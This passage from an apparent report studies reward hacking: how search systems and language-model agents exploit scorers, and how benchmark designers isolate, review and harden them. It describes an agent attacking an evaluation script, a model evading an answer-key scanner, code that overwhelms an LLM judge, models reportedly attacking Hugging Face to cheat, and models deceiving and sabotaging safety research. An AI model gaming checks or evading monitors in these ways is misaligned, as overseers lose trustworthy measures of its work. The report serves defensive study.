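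*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own earlier code, applies the same principle to whole test runs. A step earns zero if the build fails, if grading takes too long, or if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares. Counting the cases would have caught the PHP patches that stopped the test script early. The benchmark's developers also attacked their own scorers during development. After each successful attack, they added a check and ran it against both the attack and the reference solutions, to confirm that it blocked the attack without rejecting correct work.

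Failing closed, which here means counting a task as failed when the test machine can't finish it, can lower a good candidate's score for a fault it didn't cause. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a search whose test machines sometimes fail to download a file or time out because they are busy. The team leaves those tasks out when scoring the affected run. This is fair if candidates can't cause such failures, and the paper reports none that did. But a candidate that solves 15 of 30 tasks scores 50%, and if it could make the machine time out on ten of the tasks it fails, it would score 75%. Rerunning an interrupted task a few times, and counting it as failed only if it still can't finish, would remove most of the unfairness without letting candidates raise their scores this way.

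A scorer can fail closed without giving every broken candidate zero. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three model-driven search systems on ten problems in computer systems research. One candidate hit a 600-second time limit, but a repaired version finished in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of its run. They therefore recommend giving invalid programs a low score instead of discarding them. This is safe if every broken candidate scores below every working one.

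### Keeping candidates away from the scorer

Yu and colleagues tested what happens without this protection. The candidate their search evolves is an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. When they removed the container around each evaluation and stopped restoring the scoring files, the agent immediately targeted the evaluation script, and the run reported 100% on every measure.

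Normally, each evaluation runs in a container without network access. The system copies the scoring files before every edit and restores them afterwards. The search can rewrite any file in the harness, but the system undoes its changes to the scorer before the next evaluation.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let nine language models improve a harness over up to 20 rounds. Each model could read a lot while it worked, including records of earlier runs, validation scores and even the expected answers to the validation tasks. Each run of the harness, however, used a read-only copy of it, a fresh workspace, and a task description without answers or scoring fields. The scorers and the code that added up results stayed outside the run, on the host machine. The final test used 448 different tasks, started only after the harness was finished, and sent nothing back to the model.

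Fresh workspaces also keep candidates from affecting each other's scores. If a program deletes an answer file in its own temporary copy, the deletion can't give later programs a perfect score.

Other projects separate the agent from the scorer in different ways. *Multi-step SWE* runs the agent's code under a restricted user account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward file, and kills the agent's processes before it computes the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a separate environment tests each patch, so changes to the agent's environment don't carry over. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) copies only the expected output files into a new sandbox and runs the scorer there.

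A scoring system isolated from the agent still has to read the agent's output, and that output can carry an attack. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions. The code overwhelmed the language model judging those actions, which then approved wrong answers.

Separation protected Huang and colleagues' scorer, but agents could still look up a benchmark's published answers online, because some tasks required web searches and the team couldn't cut off the network. The team scanned everything that web and shell tools returned for known signs of answer keys, and gave zero to any run in which protected material reached the agent. One model, MiniMax M3, evaded the scanner. An AI audit of the complete records found the affected runs, and the team set those scores to zero as well.

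### Limiting what a search may rewrite

When a candidate is a modified copy of an existing program, some of the surrounding code may enforce the rules of the task. Cheng and colleagues compared letting a language model make limited edits inside a marked block of such a program with letting it rewrite the whole file. They found that whole-file rewrites made reward hacking significantly more frequent and subtler.

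One task was to assign AI models to graphics processors cheaply without exceeding each processor's memory. The search was allowed to rewrite the program's file, and it deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program caught the resulting error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. In another task, the search was supposed to improve only the function that chose routes for copying data between clouds. One rewritten program cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data.

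Limiting edits to a marked block would have prevented both changes, because the memory limit and the code that sends the data can sit outside that block. The paper doesn't count the exploits under each method, so the size of the effect is unclear. The mechanism is plausible, though, because rewriting the whole file exposes every check in it to changes.

An exploit can also use only code inside the block, where edits are allowed. Another task was to spread the work of a language model's "experts", specialised parts of the network, evenly across processors. One candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. Because the edit was in a permitted place, the team had to change the rule to require at least one copy of every expert.

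Restricting edits also limits the legitimate solutions a search can find. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety, after removing any code it doesn't need to change.

### A perfect score for insecure code

The search in *Harmony Harness* has two goals, tested separately: the agent's code must pass its functional tests and withstand a working attack on a known security hole. Across 30 tasks from real C and C++ projects, code written with the starting harness passed the functional tests in 66.7% of tasks, withstood the attack in 56.7%, and did both in 46.7%.

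Yu and colleagues tried a variant in which the model proposing changes read the scorer's raw error output, and the search accepted any new harness that didn't lower the functional pass rate. The winning harness scored 100% on all three measures, but when the team examined the code it wrote, they found that the code was not secure.

The container and the restored scoring files were in place throughout. The tests really ran and the attacks failed, so a faultless scorer applying the same rule would also have given 100%. The goal was misstated, because the team wanted secure code but the rule required only code that stops 30 particular attacks.

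Their main method gives the proposing model a digest of failures and uses a stricter rule for accepting changes. For each goal, it measures the gap between a harness and the best value seen so far, multiplies the gap by a weight, and keeps the larger result:

shortfall = larger of (weight × functional gap) and (weight × security gap)

A new harness replaces an old one only if its shortfall is smaller. Suppose the best score so far is 90 on both goals, and the goals have equal weight. Moving from a functional score of 70 and a security score of 60 to scores of 88 and 55 raises the average, but the search rejects the change because the larger gap grows from 30 to 35.

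This keeps the search from trading security for functionality, but it doesn't protect against a misleading score of 100 on both, because such a score has no shortfall. The real safeguard is a set of 60 more tasks kept from both the proposing model and the selection rule. Half involve the same types of crash as the search tasks, and half involve new types.

| Tasks | Starting harness, functional and secure | Evolved harness, functional and secure |
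|---|---|---|
| 30 search tasks | 46.7% | 76.7% |
| 30 unseen tasks, familiar crash types | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| 30 unseen tasks, new crash types | 36.7% | 66.7% |

Testing on unseen tasks can expose false gains from the search. When Yu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same problem, its security score rose by 20 points on the search tasks but not at all on new crash types. Some of its harnesses treated every bug as the kind most common in the search tasks. The security gain from the researchers' own method also shrank, from 36.6 points on the search tasks to 20.0 on new crash types.

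The unseen tasks detect this problem but don't prevent it, and they work only as long as the search doesn't use them. Suppose 100 harnesses are equally good and each solves half of all tasks of this kind. On any set of 30 tasks, the best will score about 73% by luck alone. A team that chose that harness for its score would need another set of unseen tasks to learn how good it was.

### Reviewers as a second measure

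A language model can also review candidates that pass the tests. In the training described in *Beam Model Technical Report*, a reviewer examined the code of each passing submission together with its tests, and a successful hack received a score of zero. The developers also looked for inconsistent grades on nearly identical patches, which can reveal a fault in the scorer even when nobody knows the exploit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* explains that an evolutionary search needs this review before it chooses parents, because a single exploit with an inflated score could otherwise dominate selection and spread through the population.

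A reviewer has to be very reliable when exploits are much easier to find than solutions. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit and one in 10 million is a real solution. A reviewer that catches 90% of exploits and never rejects a real solution still leaves ten exploits for every solution, so 91% of the accepted candidates are exploits. It would have to catch 99.9% of exploits to bring that down to 9%.

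Such a reviewer can also miss the same exploit every time, and selection will then favour that exploit. Yu and colleagues screen each change for signs that it fits only the search tasks. They hide the failure logs from the reviewing model because, they argue, a reviewer that sees a real failure can justify any edit that addresses it. They also warn that a reviewer from the same model family as the proposer may share its blind spots. They use the screen in addition to the unseen tasks.

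### Times that no chip could achieve

Some second measures need no judgement. Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends comparing a GPU program's reported time with the fastest time the hardware allows. Its example is multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of two-byte numbers on an Nvidia H100.

Each of the 4096² numbers in the result requires about 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, so the total is

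2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations

The chip can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The program also has to read two matrices and write one, about 96 MB in total, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic and data transfer can overlap, so the minimum running time is the larger of the two, 0.138 milliseconds.

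A reported time of 0.01 milliseconds is therefore false, whatever the code looks like. Even a time close to the limit is suspicious, because the calculation assumes that the chip works at full capacity throughout, starts instantly, and never reads the same number from main memory twice. No candidate can tamper with this check, because it uses only the size of the task and the chip's published specifications.

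The check misses false times that stay above the limit. If a program takes 0.4 milliseconds and a faulty timer records 0.2, the result looks possible. The limit also assumes the ordinary way of multiplying matrices. Strassen's method, published in 1969, replaces eight half-size products with seven, which would lower the arithmetic limit to about 0.12 milliseconds. And if one matrix is diagonal, a legitimate program can skip nearly all the arithmetic. Someone should therefore look at the code before calling a time below the limit an exploit.

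### Proof checkers

Formal proof checkers are the strongest scorers available. In a system such as Lean, a mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a small central program rejects the proof unless every step follows from the rules. A longer search therefore adds no false passes, as long as the checker has no bug.

The software around the checker still has to use it properly. Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder, which produces a warning instead of an error. A wrapper that checks only the exit code would count the unfinished proof as complete, much as the libtiff scripts ignored the images. An author can also assume something as an axiom, even the theorem itself. A well-designed wrapper therefore lists the axioms a proof depends on. It also compares the theorem with a protected copy, so that the search can't replace it with an easier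 one.

Even a perfect proof check can't show that the theorem expresses what its author meant. If the theorem states only that a sorting program's output is always in order, GenProg's program, which always returned an empty list, has a short, valid proof. A proof covers every possible input, including those that test cases miss, but it doesn't establish conditions left out of the theorem.

Exact checks can help even without a full proof. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for ways to rebuild a graph from a set of "cards", each showing the graph with one point removed. The early scorer compared cards by a fast summary that can be identical for different graphs. A hexagon and two separate triangles, for example, get the same summary because every point in both has two neighbours. Bérczi saw that a program might learn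 to match the summaries instead of the graphs, and switched to exact comparison, at least for the smaller graphs. The scorer also shuffled the labels on every card and counted the worst of five attempts.

AlphaEvolve then found a method that rebuilt all 896 test graphs correctly. But those graphs had at most 26 points, and Bérczi presents the wider claim as a conjecture. Bérczi calls the scoring code "immutable mathematics" because changing it changes the meaning of the experiment.

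### Whether repairs last

Stanford Scaling Intelligence keeps finding subtler exploits in KernelBench after each repair. This would happen even if every repair made the benchmark better, because people fix the exploits they notice and the ones left are hard to notice.

Suppose a scorer has three exploits, which a search finds once in every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 candidates respectively, and one candidate in 10,000 is a real solution. At first, 92% of the top-scoring candidates use an exploit. Fixing the most common exploit reduces this to 52%, and fixing the next most common reduces it to 9%. The remaining exploit may be the subtlest of the three, but the scores are far more trustworthy than before.

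Repairs seem to have ended the problem in some cases. After the agent in *Gaia2* overwhelmed its judge with code, the developers added a check on the style of its messages, and they report that this prevented reward hacking in follow-up experiments. Ofria's third attempt to hold replication rates constant also worked.

Ofria's repair lasted because it left no separate test to recognise. The scanner in *Evo-Bench* looked for known patterns, but MiniMax M3 got round it. The *Gaia2* check is closer to the scanner. Its success is weaker evidence because the repaired judge was used in only one team's experiments, whereas many outside groups have run searches against KernelBench, giving any remaining fault more chances to appear.

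Developers can look for those faults before a search finds them. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* automates this work with two AI agents. One tries to earn a reward without doing the task, the other repairs the scorer, and they repeat the cycle until the budget runs out. On three benchmarks, including KernelBench, stronger models' attacks succeeded less often against scorers that weaker models had repaired this way. This is encouraging for developers whose scorers will later face more capable searches, although some attacks still work.

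## What the cases show about systems that plan

GenProg had no model of the tests it ran, yet some of its candidates passed them by crashing. A planner, by contrast, predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses among them based on those predictions. Writers on AI risk infer from cases like GenProg that a planner that models its scorer or its safeguards will find more ways to subvert them than searches without such a model did, unless it never looks for them.

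Rogero (2026) comes close to stating the inference in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk. Rogero describes early algorithms that found high-scoring behaviour "more or less by accident", then later models that cheated deliberately, then coordinated cyberattacks. Dharna and colleagues likewise argue that large pretrained models can "supercharge" the older failures.

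A planner should be able to find more exploits than a blind search can. Suppose an exploit needs three particular steps, random mutation produces each one once in 10,000 tries, and a partial exploit earns nothing. A blind search then needs about a trillion tries, while a planner that picks the right step half the time needs about eight. In July 2026, by Rogero's account, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had to take. Random edits to a program would have been very unlikely to produce a coordinated attack on another company.

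But planning helps with honest work too. A repair that needs three particular edits also takes eight tries instead of a trillion. If planning makes real solutions easier to find by a larger factor than exploits, the share of false top scores falls. So the inference better supports claims about what a planner could find than about how often it would cheat. The studies Rogero lists have conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, found that they generally do, except for GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench gave the same general result, but with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench found that more capable models cheat less.

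### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, turned the condition "unless it never looks" into a design rule. Under his non-adversarial principle, an advanced AI and its operators should never come into conflict, so nobody should run a system that searches for ways around its safeguards. *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes the rule as not running "a search which is looking for ways to hurt us".

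*The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies the rule to an off switch. The designer should first ask how to build an agent that has no incentive to stop people from pressing the switch, and only then how to guard it. A designer who relies on the guard assumes that the agent's search will find no way around it, but the search may include strategies the designer never imagined. The people who wrote GenProg's tests made a similar assumption, with less at stake, and were proved wrong when a candidate deleted the answers. The principle still allows barriers as a backup, much as a nuclear plant has a containment building even though no one intends the core to melt.

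According to Arbital, designers can comply either by aligning an AI well enough in some area that nobody minds if its search there succeeds, or by keeping it from searching there. An evolutionary search cannot restrict itself, because it tries whatever its mutations produce. Its designer can only narrow the range it searches, for example by limiting edits to a marked block of code.

Benchmark developers welcome some searches for faults in their scorers. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one example, BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to audit benchmarks for exploitable flaws.

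The principle is hard to apply because useful searches contain unwanted ones. A robot can't fetch coffee while it is switched off, so a thorough search for ways to fetch coffee will include ways to stay switched on. Nobody has a general method for removing only the unwanted part, so the principle describes a property that a safe planner should have but not how to build one.

### Selected by a score, or pursuing it

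Drawing conclusions from these cases about systems that plan can confuse a search that selects candidates by their score with a selected candidate that itself pursues the score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate the difference with a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible tools for one that keeps water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that do well on an objective represented inside it, and behaviour alone isn't enough to determine whether it does.

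Like the bottle cap, the five-in-a-row network wasn't trying to win or to cause crashes. Evolution did the searching, and the network only turned a board position into a move. Ofria's organisms stopped replicating under test, which looks more cunning but took only a comparison with a stored number. These cases are good evidence that selection by score finds faults in scorers, but they aren't direct evidence of what a candidate with aims would do.

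Unlike the network, Playfun pursued a score by searching ahead at run time. But its moves could change only the game, not the code that judged it, so it isn't an example of a planner attacking its scorer. Its pause in Tetris exploited a misstated goal, which supports the narrower claim that a planner will find unwanted ways to satisfy a bad objective.

Recent language models provide better evidence for that. When Yu and colleagues removed the protections around their scoring files, the agent in their search immediately targeted the evaluation script. The July attacks are a larger example. Even these cases don't establish what the models were pursuing, since a model might cheat to get a high score, to finish an assigned task, or because similar behaviour had worked in training.

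A selected system can also plan towards something other than its score. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, the agent may learn to seek red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, such an agent would plan competently to reach the furniture.

### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a system trained with reward does not necessarily seek reward. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward, and doubts that reinforcement learning will generally produce one.

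Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising trash and picking it up. The agent may later work out what the button does, but it has no particular reason to press it, because training has strengthened its trash-collecting rather than any plan to press the button.

Training does select agents with high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that correlates with reward, such as collecting trash. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't plan their lives around doing so. Turner also argues that an intelligent trash collector would avoid the button, because pressing it would change what the agent cares about and leave more trash on the floor.

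That last point is less reassuring. Turner quotes a colleague, Quintin Pope, as saying that such an agent would probably want to control the button anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. A planner could therefore have a motive to interfere with its scorer even if it didn't value the score.

The objection also depends on what happens during training. Turner accepts that if an agent presses the button by accident early on, it will become more likely to press it again, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model the effects of pressing it. In many of this report's cases, the exploit was within reach from the start, so selection would have kept it whether or not anything was seeking reward.

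Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will come to favour seeking reward. Steve Byrnes answered that if reward closely matches task completion in the early examples, the system may adopt the task as its goal and then avoid experiences that would change that goal. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible if there are always small differences between reward and task completion.

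A toy model shows what they disagree about. Suppose a system starts with some tendency to do the task and some tendency to do whatever earns reward, and each reward strengthens the tendency that produced it. In a simple version,

odds of pursuing reward after n episodes = starting odds × e^(η × d × n)

Here d is the extra reward per episode from pursuing reward instead of the task, and η is how strongly each reward changes the system. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, η of 0.1 and d of 0.01, the two tendencies become equally strong after about 6,900 episodes. If pursuing reward always earns the same as doing the task, d is zero and the odds never change. If the system has no tendency to pursue reward at the start, the odds start and stay at zero, which is close to Turner's view.

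Language models probably begin reinforcement learning with some concept of reward, because their earlier training included text about rewards, graders and tests. Turner acknowledges in the essay that he hadn't analysed the effect of this earlier training. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. The objection doesn't cover a program like playfun, which its author built to choose by score.

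### What one training run did to a model

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A model that follows its grader behaves like one that follows its developers when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the grader's criteria conflict with the developers' wishes.

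The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

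| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. So the main change was that it mostly kept its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished.

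The tendency to side with the grader on coding style, such as which quotation marks to use, also rose on average during training. Responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders, changed little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

These results count against a strong reading of Turner, in which training by reward wouldn't produce reward-seeking at all, but they don't show that reward had become the model's main aim. Højmark and colleagues measure how far beliefs about the grader change behaviour, which doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses it as a means to something else. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

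### Dispositions that blind search lacks

GenProg chose its edits with fixed probabilities, regardless of whether an edit would fix the program or crash it. A language model's training affects which actions it proposes, so two planners that could both find an exploit may use it at very different rates.

In December, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model behaviour that includes a reward-hacking test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives reward-hacking rates over 25 scenarios, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan's own announcement puts five of these two companies' models between 0.7% and 9.5%, so its lowest figure is slightly below iAfrica's.

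The models exploited loopholes in the same scenarios at different rates, so a loophole alone doesn't determine how often a planner will exploit it. The spread also counts against the simplest form of the inference, that a better planner always cheats more. Flagship models had the lowest rates, and they are unlikely to have missed the exploits through lack of skill.

A model that can solve a task honestly gains less by cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents programming problems with test files that they could read and edit. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers on 0.7% of 145 clear problems. It did so on four of nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. The study doesn't show why the rates differ. Gabor and colleagues also found that hacking by Anthropic's reasoning models fell as the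 models improved, but they couldn't rule out that it had only moved to harder tasks.

A low rate also doesn't show whether a model considered an exploit and rejected it or never looked for one. That difference matters a great deal for the non-adversarial principle. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues found examples of models that treated a choice between user and grader as a test and picked the answer they expected the evaluators to want.

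Twenty-five scenarios are also a small sample of what agents do. If a model would cheat in 11% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 25 has about a 5% chance of including none of the ones where it cheats, however many times each is run. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which uses different tests, reports exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% for 13 models. So 62.8% is a result for one model on one set of tasks, not a general rate of cheating.

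Training can also make models more inclined to misbehave. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat during training, when passing the check earns the reward whether or not they did the work. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Misbehaviour fell sharply when the training instructions explicitly allowed the cheating, and rose when they strictly forbade it. Anthropic theorises that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to connect cheating with other wrongdoing.

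Asking a trained model not to cheat may do little. Rogero reprints results from the evaluator METR in which models cheated 80% of the time under the original instructions and still cheated 80% of the time with "Please do not cheat" added.

### Low rates over many tasks

Gray Swan argues that even the best results are not reassuring, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day, so the rate of cheating needs to be very close to zero. The table assumes that each chance is independent and as tempting as those in the test.

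| Model | Rate in the test | Chance of cheating at least once in 10 opportunities | In 100 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

These figures may be too high for ordinary work, which may offer fewer or less tempting chances to cheat than a test designed to provide them. The differences between models would still matter. Over 1,000 opportunities like those in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times.

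A low rate of exploits gives less protection when a search process uses the model to write its candidates. Suppose that out of every 1,000 candidates, 8 get a top score by exploiting the scorer and 1 gets a top score honestly. About 89% of the top scorers are then exploits, even though more than 99% of the candidates are honest attempts.
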